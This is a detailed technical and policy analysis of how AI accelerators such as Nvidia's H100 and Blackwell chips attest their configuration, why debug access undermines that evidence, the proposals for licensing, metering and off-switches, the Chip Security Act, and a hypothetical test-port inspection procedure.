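*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) gives Nvidia's own account of attestation on the H100. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) adds some of the missing detail from Nvidia's patents, presentations and open-source driver code. Together they describe six steps in attestation.

1. Measured boot: the chip starts from a program that nobody can change. This program checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware before running it. The chip also measures its firmware and certain security fuses.
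2. Challenge: the auditor's software sends a fresh random number, called a nonce.
3. Measurements: the chip gathers its measurements into a list, which has 64 records on the H100.
4. Signature: the chip signs the list and the nonce together, using its attestation key.
5. Certificate chain: the software checks five linked certificates. The first contains the public half of the attestation key, and the chip signs it with its permanent identity key. Nvidia signs the certificate for the identity key, and the other three lead up to Nvidia's root certificate.
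6. Comparison: the software downloads Nvidia's signed reference values for the driver and firmware versions named in the report. If any measurement doesn't match, the chip fails.

The nonce stops an operator from reusing an old report, but the operator could still pass the challenge to a different genuine chip. The certificate identifies the chip that signed the report, so the auditor would also need a record of which chip is in which machine.

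Nertney says that Nvidia fuses a private identity key into each H100 and then destroys every other copy of the key. An auditor has to trust that Nvidia has done this, and anyone with a surviving copy could forge that chip's reports.

If each of the report's 64 records holds a 384-bit hash, the records total about 3 kilobytes, compared with 80 gigabytes of HBM. The operator therefore discloses very little, and none of the measurements that Nertney or Gu and colleagues describe comes from model weights.

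### Why every measurement depends on debug state

An operator who can write through an open debug module can change what a chip reports, and signing the report doesn't prevent this. The operator could replace the hash of altered firmware with the approved version's hash before the chip signs the report, or let the chip measure approved firmware and then overwrite the code while it runs. If the debug module can also access the attestation key, the operator could copy the key and sign reports on an ordinary computer.

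In all these cases, the signature would be valid and the measurements would match. A correct firmware hash is therefore good evidence only if debug access was closed while the chip computed, stored and signed it. For the hash to describe the firmware running now, debug access must also have stayed closed since then.

The same problem affects the debug state in the report, because someone who can change a firmware hash may also be able to change "open" to "closed". A chip designer can avoid this by keeping the debug record in a circuit that the debug port can't write to. The designer can also make the signing key depend on debug state, so that an unlocked chip can't produce the usual signature. The record should also cover past debug sessions, since they may have left altered code in memory.

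### Debug state in SPDM, DICE and Caliptra

Many chips send their reports using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a set of messages published by DMTF, an industry association for computer-management standards. One device requests certificates or measurements and the other replies. In February 2026, ISO/IEC published the SPDM specifications as an international standard, *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

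Documentation from NVIDIA (2025) lists eight SPDM requests that its network devices support. None of them reads memory at an address the requester chooses, as a debug module does. An auditor using them could obtain only the values that the device's designers chose to report. This protects the workload but prevents the auditor from checking any other settings.

DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) includes a standard field for device mode. The field can show whether a device is in manufacturing mode or normal use, whether debugging is active, and whether debugging has been active since the last reset. It also distinguishes debugging that can alter the device from debugging that only observes it. This information is close to what an auditor needs, but manufacturers decide which measurements their devices report, so a chip can support SPDM without providing this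 field.

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, makes a chip's keys depend on the firmware it runs. The chip holds a secret, s0, that only its start-up hardware or code can read. If m1 and m2 are the measurements of the first two layers of firmware, and F is a function that nobody can practically reverse, then:

- s1 = F(s0, m1)
- s2 = F(s1, m2)

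Each layer derives its keys from its own secret. Altering the first layer changes m1, and so changes s1, s2 and every key derived from them. A chip running altered firmware therefore can't recreate the keys it had with the approved version. If the designer includes the debug setting in m1, starting the chip with its debug port open changes the keys too. DICE certificates can also carry a flag that marks a device as being in debug mode.

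The H100 seems to work similarly. Gu and colleagues report that it derives its attestation key from measurements that include security fuses, but they don't say whether any of those fuses controls debug access.

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2022 for use inside larger chips. It follows DICE and includes the state of its debug lock in its measurements and certificates. Its hardware also clears its secrets when someone unlocks debugging, so an unlocked chip can't sign with its normal keys. This is stronger than a flag, because the auditor doesn't have to rely on an unlocked chip to report its state accurately. However, Caliptra reads the debug state from a signal that the surrounding chip supplies. If an accelerator's designer connected that signal wrongly, or left one debug module out of it, Caliptra could keep signing while that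 module was open.

### The H100's three modes

Nvidia calls its protection for workloads confidential computing. On the H100, it has three settings.

- Off: the chip works normally, without the extra encryption and access controls.
- On: the chip encrypts data that it exchanges with the server's processor and blocks most outside access. It disables the test port and the performance counters, and the management controller can get only basic information about the card's health.
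- Developer tools: the same protections apply, except that programmers can use the performance counters to find out why their code is slow.

Nvidia disables the counters because their readings could reveal what a workload is doing, but this also stops an auditor from using them to estimate operation counts.

The report distinguishes developer-tools mode from full protection. According to the release notes for the software's first general release, chips started in this mode "will be clearly identified, and the attestation will fail" (NVIDIA, 2024). Later release notes, which also cover Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, include the same warning (NVIDIA, 2025).

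However, an operator can still run jobs on a chip that has failed attestation or never attempted it. In full confidential mode, the driver rejects workloads until either Nvidia's verification software or the user sets a ready flag. In developer-tools mode, the flag is already set. The auditor would therefore have to request and check the report to find out whether the chip had passed.

In the 2024 release, developer-tools mode supported tools that measure a program's performance but not Nvidia's debugger for GPU programs, so it has less to do with hardware debugging than its name suggests. The failed check shows that Nvidia can make a less protected mode visible in the report, but not that the report would reveal someone unlocking a management processor's debug module.

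The operator controls the mode through the server's main processor or its management controller. A change takes effect only after the GPU resets, and the firmware then erases the GPU's memory and registers before anyone can use it again. An operator running a job with the protections off therefore couldn't turn them on for an inspection without stopping the job and reloading the model.

Confidential mode hides much of the chip's configuration from the server. Gu and colleagues tried to read, four bytes at a time, the whole 16-megabyte region through which a server reaches an H100's control registers. On a chip with the mode off, roughly 333,000 of about 4.2 million reads (7.94%) returned something other than zero or an error code. On a chip with the mode on, only 1,042 did. Nearly all the others returned zero, so the reader couldn't tell a hidden register from an empty one. Gu and colleagues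 couldn't determine what most of the registers that stayed readable do, and called on Nvidia to explain them. An auditor who wants the workload protected would therefore lose most direct readings over PCIe and have to rely mainly on the signed report.

### Which measurements an outsider can interpret

Nvidia has not published a full specification of confidential computing on the H100. Gu and colleagues describe the 64 records as hashes of components such as firmware and configuration, but do not say which record covers which component. Nvidia's patents and one of its presentations name different processors as the one that produces the report. An auditor can check that each hash has the value Nvidia expects, but may not know which settings the hash covers.

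Nvidia is more open about some of its other products. Its *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains each measurement from the ConnectX-9, a network card. The table compares that document with the published accounts of the H100.

| Fact | H100 | ConnectX-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | Certificate for a key unique to the chip | Certificates, and codes for the type of card |
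| Firmware | Version identifiers and hashes | Version numbers and hashes |
| Oldest firmware allowed | Not described | Minimum security version |
| Hardware settings | Certain security fuses, not named | Two hashes, without reference values |
| Security mode | Developer-tools mode fails the check | No separate entry |
| Debug state | Not described | Debug tokens in use, or applied since the last reset |
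| Enabled links | Not described | No separate entry |

The ConnectX-9's debug entry is the most useful one for an auditor. A debug token gives its holder extra access to the card. For each of three kinds of token, one bit shows whether the token is in use and another shows whether someone has applied it since the last reset. The reference value has all these bits clear, so a card fails even if an operator unlocked it and removed the token before the check. Resetting the card would clear the record, but the card would then have to load and measure its firmware again.

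The ConnectX-9 also reports a minimum security version, the oldest it will accept, for each of three firmware components. This lets an auditor see whether the operator could later return to old, flawed firmware, as was possible on Intel's management engine. Nvidia added this entry in version 1.3.0 of the measurement list but doesn't supply a reference value for it, so the auditor has to decide which minimum is acceptable.

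The two hashes of hardware settings are harder to use. One covers settings specific to the individual card. The other might be the same on every card of one model. If so, an auditor could collect it from thousands of cards and look for any that differ, but a different hash would not show which setting had changed.

A manufacturer could publish a list like this for an accelerator without revealing anything about the workload. Nvidia already publishes one for the ConnectX-9, which sits beside accelerators in many servers. Neither device's measurements would show how many operations a training run used or which model was in memory.

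### Blackwell and multi-GPU systems

Blackwell GPUs keep the same basic arrangement, including the fused signing key, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. The biggest change for an auditor is the number of chips that can work together under protection.

In August 2025, Nvidia's software limited each protected virtual machine (a software-defined computer that shares physical hardware with others) to one Blackwell GPU. Hopper, the H100's generation, had a separate eight-GPU mode that didn't encrypt NVLink traffic between the GPUs. In a more recent article, Nvidia says that systems with B200 or B300 chips support confidential computing on up to eight GPUs with NVLink encryption. Eight GPUs are enough to run many large models, but a frontier training cluster is much larger.

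Operators required to keep confidential computing on would lose some performance. In Nvidia's tests of a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on B300 chips, throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on how many requests the system handled at once and how long they were. The tests covered only inference (running a trained model), and training involves far more traffic between chips.

A GPU's report is also only part of the evidence. Blackwell's memory isolation and code verification depend on a trusted execution environment on the server's main processor, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models from the most capable states. Nvidia's verification service therefore checks measurements from both the GPU and the processor. An auditor would have to trust Intel or AMD as well as Nvidia, and a flaw in the processor's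 protections could weaken the GPU's.

### ACAI's check at accelerator set-up

*ACAI* (Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that lets protected virtual machines on Arm processors use accelerators. Setting up an accelerator in this system includes closing debug access.

1. The hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, resets the accelerator. The reset disables all debug configurations.
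2. The hypervisor fills in the accelerator's PCIe configuration space, a set of registers that includes the address ranges through which the server reaches the device.
3. Trusted firmware on the Arm processor resets the accelerator again, arranges encryption for the PCIe link and requests the accelerator's own attestation.
4. Other trusted firmware measures the PCIe configuration, including the sizes of the address ranges.
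5. That firmware attaches the accelerator's attestation to the virtual machine's report, so a remote party can check both.

The server's trusted firmware makes the PCIe measurement, so the auditor has evidence about the accelerator that doesn't come only from the accelerator. The measurement wouldn't reveal the accelerator's firmware version or most of its fuse settings, which would still have to come from the accelerator's own report.

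ACAI assumes that the accelerator shuts off its debug logic when it resets, and that the manufacturer built this function correctly. The combined report describes the device's configuration at start-up, so an auditor would need another check to detect a debug port that someone reopened later. Sridhara and colleagues built their prototype on Arm's simulator because no production processor yet had the features it needed. They used the prototype with a GPU and a programmable chip. The design doesn't require changes to the accelerator's hardware, so it might suit older chips that can't protect a workload by themselves.

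### What a valid report leaves open

The reference values come from the manufacturer. A matching hash shows that the chip loaded the firmware Nvidia released, but not whether Nvidia hid a function in that firmware. Reading the firmware would help an auditor check, but Nvidia began encrypting it, starting with the T4 GPU, to stop attackers from searching it for flaws, so independent reviewers can't read it either.

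Nvidia also runs the online service that most customers use to check reports. According to Nertney, the service fetches reference values for whatever driver version the chip reports, so an older version can pass until Nvidia revokes it. The service can also apply a policy that accepts known mismatches. An auditor should therefore ask for the signed measurements themselves and decide which versions to allow. Nvidia provides software for checking reports locally, but a computer without an internet connection may not have the latest revocation data.

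An auditor could test some of Nvidia's claims on real chips. Thiergart and colleagues recommend that, before accepting delivery, buyers check that a sample of accelerators rejects unsigned firmware, blocks the server from protected memory and produces valid attestations. Such tests could find a protection that doesn't work, but they would be much less likely to find a secret way around it, such as the factory key in the ProASIC3.

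Attestation also provides more evidence about how a chip started than about what it did afterwards. Nvidia says the check typically happens once, at start-up. Nertney says that the H100's hardware prevents changes to its firmware between loading and the next reset, which would keep the original hash accurate. But if an attacker exploits a flaw in the running firmware, the recorded hash stays the same.

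Repeated checks at unpredictable times would help detect changes of mode. If an operator turned confidential computing off 10% of the time, a single random check would have a 10% chance of catching it off, and 30 independent checks would have a 96% chance of doing so at least once. The operator would have to answer each check quickly, because a delay could give it time to reset the chip and turn the protections back on.

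Physical attacks are the hardest limit to overcome. Nvidia's threat model covers devices that record traffic on a server's PCIe connections but excludes sophisticated physical attacks. The H100 doesn't encrypt its HBM, because Nvidia considers memory inside the package safe from common tools. Gu and colleagues call opening the package and probing its connections to the memory highly impractical. That may be true for a thief in someone else's data centre, but a state that owns the chips could practise on as many as it liked. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published physical attacks that defeated trusted execution environments on servers' main processors, and Nvidia's protections partly depend on those environments.

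An attacker who extracted one GPU's identity key could forge reports only for that GPU, because each GPU has its own key. Faking the configuration of 10,000 accelerators this way would require extracting 10,000 keys, unless the attacker found a flaw that the chips share or obtained one of Nvidia's certificate-signing keys. With a signing key, the attacker could create identities for chips that Nvidia never made, so an auditor would also want a list of genuine identities from the factory.

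## Proposals for verifying accelerator use in hardware

A signed report mainly describes how a chip started. Most researchers who want hardware to support AI rules also want to know how much work the chip has done since then and which other chips it exchanged data with. Some also want a way to stop the chip. Ansari sorts the published ideas into 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Several, such as cloud billing records, export controls and site inspections, require no change to the chip.

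Ansari rates each mechanism as deployable now, near-term, in need of research, or speculative. Most of the deployable mechanisms provide coarse monitoring or administrative control. Counting operations on the chip, proving how a developer trained a model, and building an off-switch into the hardware all need more research, although a treaty would depend most on these three. Ansari based the ratings on published work and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed, so a company with an unpublished prototype could be further ahead than the ratings show.

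### Firmware checks and operating licences

CNAS proposes putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware and software are valid and up to date and, where a rule requires it, that the chip has a current operating licence. If a check failed, the module would stop the chip from working. This would force the operator to replace old firmware with a known flaw, which attestation only lets an auditor notice.

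CNAS suggests introducing the scheme in stages, starting with a firmware update that adds an early form of licence to exported chips. Current chips have some of the parts the scheme needs. In 2024, CNAS estimated that leading firms could finish the rest in 18 months to four years. Ansari cites a further four years for such chips to become widespread. The scheme would also need a record of who owns each chip, and some inspections.

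Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a licence that a chip can check without an internet connection. O'Gara and colleagues divide this "offline licensing" into three parts: a signed file that permits a set amount of computation, a meter that tracks the computation, and a circuit that slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. In RAND's version, an unlicensed GPU runs at 1% of its normal performance. Intel has sold a similar system, Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features on its processors.

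The chip makes three checks before it accepts a licence.

- The signature must match a public key in memory that nobody can change, so the operator can't write its own licences.
- The licence number must be higher than that of the last licence used, so an old licence can't work twice.
- The device number in the licence must match the chip's own, so one licence can't serve many chips.

All three depend on configuration. Someone with write access through an open debug module might be able to reset the last licence number or refill the allowance directly, and the signature check wouldn't prevent either. A licensing scheme therefore needs a closed debug port, as attestation does.

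### Performance counters as a meter

A licence or legal threshold must be based on a measurable quantity, such as uses of the arithmetic units, bytes moved to and from memory, traffic over NVLink or PCIe, energy or clock cycles. O'Gara and colleagues report the argument that clock cycles are a good choice because they are easy to count and relatively hard to falsify.

A cycle count gives only an upper limit on the work done, because a chip also uses cycles while it waits for data. Suppose a chip can perform at most 10^15 operations per second. If 1,000 such chips run for 30 days, they can't exceed 2.6 × 10^24 operations, so an auditor could confirm from the cycle counts alone that they stayed below a threshold of 10^25. With 5,000 chips, the limit would be 1.3 × 10^25. The real total might still be under the threshold, but the auditor would need a count of actual operations to confirm it.

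Ansari compares three ways to build the meter. One spreads it across thousands of small circuits on the chip, and another puts it in a separate processor inside a sealed enclosure. The third reuses existing performance counters, such as those in the H100. Ansari judges this the cheapest but also the weakest against an adversary, because Nvidia meant the counters for debugging. Ansari suggests using the counters for domestic regulation in the near term, where cloud providers cooperate, and developing the sealed processor for international agreements.

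Even the domestic use conflicts with the H100's full confidential mode, which turns the counters off. An auditor therefore can't have both a passing report and readable counters. Nvidia could probably resolve this by having the chip add up its operations and sign a coarse total, perhaps once a week, without releasing the detailed readings.

### Limits on which chips can exchange data

Kulp and colleagues also proposed the fixed set, a group of chips that can exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside. Ansari mentions an outside limit of less than 1 gigabyte per second, suggested in a US Commerce Department request for comment. By comparison, an H100's NVLink connections can carry 900 gigabytes per second. Each chip's root of trust would check for altered firmware or added chips and disable the chip if it found either.

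Ansari rates chip-level limits of this kind as speculative. Nobody has published an analysis of what limit would prevent frontier training while leaving other scientific computing usable. Chips in large clusters also fail regularly, so the owner needs a secure way to replace a chip in a fixed set. O'Gara and colleagues list this as an open question.

The proposed adjustable cap is a looser alternative that limits how many other chips each chip can exchange data with. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and verifies the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. It also stores its maximum number of partners, which only an authorised body can change. An attacker would probably try to alter the stored number or forge an instruction to raise it.

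Encryption could enforce either limit. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how to form an encrypted cluster in which a small trusted processor beside each accelerator manages the keys.

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others, using their identities.
2. Each trusted processor lists the devices that its accelerator will send data to.
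3. It obtains their public keys, either from a governing body that has to approve the connections or from a local table.
4. It generates a random session key for its accelerator's outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key for each approved recipient and sends it.
6. Each recipient decrypts the session key and can check that the sender is also approved.
7. The recipient loads the key into its decryption hardware, and the accelerators can start exchanging data.

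A device outside the declared cluster would receive only data it couldn't read. If the governing body had to approve connections, it would also have a list of every chip in the cluster, which boundary scan can't provide.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. Encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic, at 900 × 10^9 bytes per second, would therefore take about 3% of the chip's peak rate of 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second. Encrypting its PCIe traffic would take about 0.5%, and its HBM traffic about 11%. Dedicated circuits could do the encryption without slowing the arithmetic units. Blackwell chips can already encrypt NVLink traffic, but a regulator would still need to control which chips receive the keys.

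O'Gara and colleagues point out that operators could also try to get around the limit by sending data over PCIe to the server's main processor and from there to other accelerators. This would be slower than NVLink, and a designer could add delay to make it less attractive. Training that needs little communication is a bigger long-term problem. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a model whose training sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes. If developers can train frontier models this way, an auditor could verify every cluster's size correctly and still miss that several clusters were training the same model.

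### A separate processor inside a sealed enclosure

Petrie and Aarne's wider proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A guarantee processor beside the accelerator collects data about the accelerator's activity and checks it against a rule. A secure enclosure around both makes tampering visible or disables the hardware if someone breaks in. The processor then signs a certificate stating whether the operator complied, which the operator can show to an auditor without handing over the underlying data. The design would be open source so that rival governments could examine it.

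The guarantee processor could use five sources of data.

| Source | What it could help verify | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory (HBM) | Claims about the model's architecture; snapshots for a later audit | Confidential computing blocks reads by other devices |
| Instructions | The kind of work the chip is doing | The chip has to carry out the instructions as sent |
| Network traffic | How several chips share a job | The processor has to see all the traffic |
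| Performance counters | Operation counts, memory access patterns and link use | The H100's full confidential mode disables them |
| Power use | Whether the other readings are plausible | Other heavy computing can look similar |

Petrie and Aarne recommend combining several sources, because an attacker would then have to falsify all of them consistently. Power readings are useful for this because they are hard to fake without altering the hardware. A flexHEG prototype already measures power, but Ansari found no published error rate for identifying AI training from power use.

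Reading memory would reveal the most, and Nvidia lets other devices read HBM directly. A guarantee processor in a spare PCIe slot might therefore be able to inspect the memory of existing accelerators. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated operator might fake these readings as they pass through other components. They also note that, as of 2025, Nvidia's confidential computing feature blocked such reads, so Nvidia might have to change that feature.

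One proposal for stronger evidence is an interlock, a component that all data must pass through to enter or leave the accelerator. The auditor then wouldn't have to trust the accelerator's own reports of its traffic or know much about its internal design. The closer the interlock is to the chip's arithmetic units, the faster it has to be. An H100 transfers about 3 terabytes per second to and from HBM, compared with 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink and 128 gigabytes per second over PCIe.

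A modified network card may be the easiest interlock to add, because operators can already replace one supplier's card with another's. It would cover traffic between servers but not the NVLink traffic between accelerators in the same server. It could therefore support a claim about a training run across many servers, but traffic from a smaller run inside one server might not pass through it.

Building the guarantee processor into the accelerator would solve this but take much longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take roughly one to four years to change the leading designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for frontier work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. A firmware update would be quicker, because Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small RISC-V cores, some of which run a system processor with access to the whole chip, including its memory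 controllers. But outsiders would find the code harder to check on a proprietary chip, and an unlocked debug module might let the operator change it.

The enclosure also needs development, partly because it must let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from a chip such as Nvidia's B200. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably break the best enclosures available today, but that the cost per device is hard to estimate. If it were $100,000, altering 10,000 accelerators would cost $1 billion.

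### Off-switches spread across the chip

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks among an accelerator's ordinary circuits. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as part of an addition or the routing of data, and must regularly receive authorization to keep that function working.

1. The block generates a random number and sends it out through the operator to an authoriser.
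2. The authoriser signs a licence for that number and returns it.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuit and, if it is valid, adds to a usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops the function it controls.

The allowance also returns to zero when the chip loses power. A chip that is stolen or cut off from the network therefore stops without a shutdown signal.

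The design relies on having many blocks for its security, since an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the logic around them. Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. The main version of the block stores only a public key, so it holds no secret that an attacker could extract.

Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors may be too few once designers add protection against electrical faults and side-channel attacks. This objection probably affects the size of the blocks more than whether the approach works. Blocks four times as large would still occupy only about 2% of the chip, and leaks from the main version matter less because it doesn't store a secret key. Petrie also suggests including several kinds of block, some with different cryptography and some with none, so that a single mathematical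 breakthrough wouldn't unlock the whole chip.

The scheme would be difficult to introduce. Nobody can add the blocks to existing chips, and designers would have to fit them into new ones without slowing the surrounding circuits. A faulty block could stop legitimate work. If the authoriser permanently lost its signing keys, every chip that depended on them would stop. A thief who copied the keys could license chips without limit. Petrie recommends keeping backups of the keys in separate places, requiring several parties to approve each licence, and issuing licences that last for days so that a network failure doesn't halt a data centre.

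Petrie's list of attacks covers electrical faults, circuit editing and compromised manufacturing, but not test access. The usage allowance is stored in a register, and if that register is on a scan chain, someone who can use the chain might shift in a full allowance without a licence. If designers leave the register off the chain, the factory will need another way to test thousands of blocks, perhaps a self-test in each one. Designers would have to resolve this before anyone could rely on the design.

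### Configuration facts and the test port

The table compares what the proposals depend on. The entries for debug and test access are inferred from where each design stores its keys, limits and counts.

| Proposal | Main data used | Configuration facts it depends on | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS security module | Firmware and software versions; licence | Identity, firmware version, debug state | Some parts exist on current chips |
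| RAND offline licence | Licence; amount of work done | Identity, fused key, firmware version, debug state | Intel has sold a similar product for its processors |
| RAND fixed set | Identities of connected chips | Identity, enabled links, firmware version, debug state | Concept |
| Adjustable cap | Identities and number of connected chips | Identity, enabled links, stored cap, debug state | Concept, though link encryption exists |
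| flexHEG | Up to five sources | Identity, security mode, the guarantee processor's firmware and debug state | Early prototype that measures power |
| Embedded off-switches | Licence; each block's own count | Built-in public key, closed test access | Paper design |

Every proposal depends on some of the configuration facts that an auditor might want to check independently. The off-switches depend on the fewest because each block treats everything outside itself, including the chip's firmware, as untrusted. But they would show only that a chip has had permission to work, not what it did.

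None of these designs uses the test port for auditing, and Ansari's 20 mechanisms don't include it. The closest is physical inspection, where an inspector could read the port as one of several checks. Using test and debug logic for an audit is therefore an extrapolation from the published proposals. FlexHEG is the most natural starting point. A guarantee processor inside the enclosure could connect to the accelerator's test port, read a short list of configuration registers and sign the result, so that neither the operator nor the auditor handled the raw connection.

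This might let the auditor check the accelerator's settings without relying on its firmware. But the guarantee processor would then have debug access, so a flaw in the processor could expose the weights or let an attacker change the settings it was supposed to report. The enclosure would also keep inspectors from plugging into the port from outside, so the designers would have to choose between an internal connection and an external one.

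### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

American lawmakers have concentrated on the simpler question of where exported chips end up. A server in a known place can send a chip a random number, check the chip's signed reply and time the exchange. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down the area.

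An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but a regulator can treat an unexplained delay as a failed check. The more serious attack is to copy the chip's private key onto a device in an approved country, so location checks also depend on the root of trust and on closed debug access. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s, though Dorsey was writing in support of a law that would encourage it.

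Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the original bill as requiring security mechanisms on advanced chips before export and requiring reports to the government about suspected diversion or tampering. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the bill set a 180-day deadline for location verification. It also required the Commerce Department to study tamper prevention and workload verification within a year, after which the department could require further mechanisms.

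Later versions gave exporters more choice. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) accepts timed location checks, periodic audits at the customer's site, or certificates from an American company that keeps control of the chips. An amendment by Representative Bill Huizenga (2026) starts with an assessment of which mechanisms could reliably detect diverted chips.

By November 2026, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act, although the Trump administration hadn't endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval the Act needed agreed to keep it in the final package, according to unnamed people familiar with the negotiations cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still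 had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

Eastland describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring. If the final text still allows either, some exporters could comply without new hardware. A location check would show where a chip is, but not its firmware version, its debug state or the workload it is running. The original bill's study of workload verification was closer to what an auditor of AI training would need, but it didn't commit the government to requiring anything.

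### The argument about backdoors

Nvidia's public slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The company argues that a built-in way for outsiders to control a chip would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit. The extraction of the ProASIC3's factory key gives this argument some support.

Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, but outsiders can't check this by reading the firmware, because it is encrypted.

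Supporters of the Act reply that it doesn't require anything Nvidia rejects. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause saying the bill may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Fund goes too far in saying that the Act forbids these mechanisms, because the quoted clause doesn't stop a company from building them.

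Nvidia's objection is therefore stronger against operating licences and off-switches than against location checks. Ansari adds the political objection that if one country can disable another's chips remotely, the second depends on the first for a resource it may consider vital. Requiring several governments to approve each licence would spread that power, but no one has worked out the details. To address the fear of hidden functions, Petrie and Aarne propose that outsiders examine the open design and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips.

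The two sides have also argued about whether tracking would work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia had told him privately that it could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment.

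Nvidia has since acted more in line with Foster's account. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software assesses a chip's location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia will inspect some sites after delivery but hasn't announced penalties for customers who don't comply.

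This makes it hard to argue that location tracking is infeasible when customers cooperate, but it doesn't show that the software would withstand an operator who alters the servers it runs on. It also doesn't resolve Nvidia's objection to stronger forms of access, which would apply more strongly to an audit through the debug port than to a location check. A location check sends out a signed reply, whereas a debug module can read memory and change settings, so a foreign buyer would have good reason to ask who else could use it.

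## Reading an accelerator through its test port during an inspection

A chip buyer might accept debug access more readily if it lasted a few minutes, covered only a few chosen chips and both sides watched. The procedure here is hypothetical and combines recommended methods for inspecting data centres with test-port functions that some chips already have. The manufacturer would have to supply the rest, including a list of registers that inspectors may read.

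### The steps of a hypothetical inspection

1. Choose: the inspectors pick a random sample from the operator's list of chips and give short notice.
2. Check: they compare each chip's seals with photographs from the last visit.
3. Request a signed report: with the port still closed, they send the chip a fresh random number and collect its attestation.
4. Connect: they attach a reader, a small device that drives the wires of the test port and records what comes back.
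5. Authorise: the holders of the unlock key approve a message that opens the port on this one chip.
6. Read: the reader collects the chip's identity, fuse settings and debug state.
7. Compare: the inspectors check these values against the factory's records, the reference values and the signed report.
8. Close: they reset the chip, confirm that the port now refuses the same commands, and collect a second signed report.
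9. Reseal: they attach new numbered seals, and both sides photograph them.

The inspectors have to get the first signed report before they unlock the debug logic. A chip built around Caliptra clears its secrets when someone opens its debug logic, so it couldn't sign normally afterwards. On any chip, the debug state would read "open" in step 6 because the inspectors had opened it, so they need a record of earlier debug sessions from that step, if the chip keeps one.

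If unlocking the test port requires a reset, the ordinary registers lose their contents, so inspectors can directly read only what the chip stores permanently, such as its fuses. The direct reading is most useful where firmware writes the signed report. For example, if altered firmware reports that a performance limit is in force but the fuse that sets the limit is blank, the direct reading will not match the report.

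The comparison in step 7 needn't involve every setting. *Empowering Data Centers for Next Generation Trusted Computing (2022)* describes accelerators that summarise their configuration in one register. Each time a setting takes effect, the chip replaces the register's value with a hash of the old value and the new setting, so each sequence of settings produces a different result. The auditor needs only to compare the final value with the manufacturer's list of approved results. A mismatch wouldn't show which setting was wrong, but the auditor could then use the port to help find it.

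### Choosing the chips and checking the seals

An inspector first has to confirm that the object in the rack is a working accelerator. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the alleged scheme used non-working replica servers with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for servers already shipped to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the credentials of everyone who accompanies the inspectors, examining labels for tampering and confirming that the equipment operates. A test-port reading would expose a replica that contained no electronics, but not one with a small circuit that returned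 the right bits.

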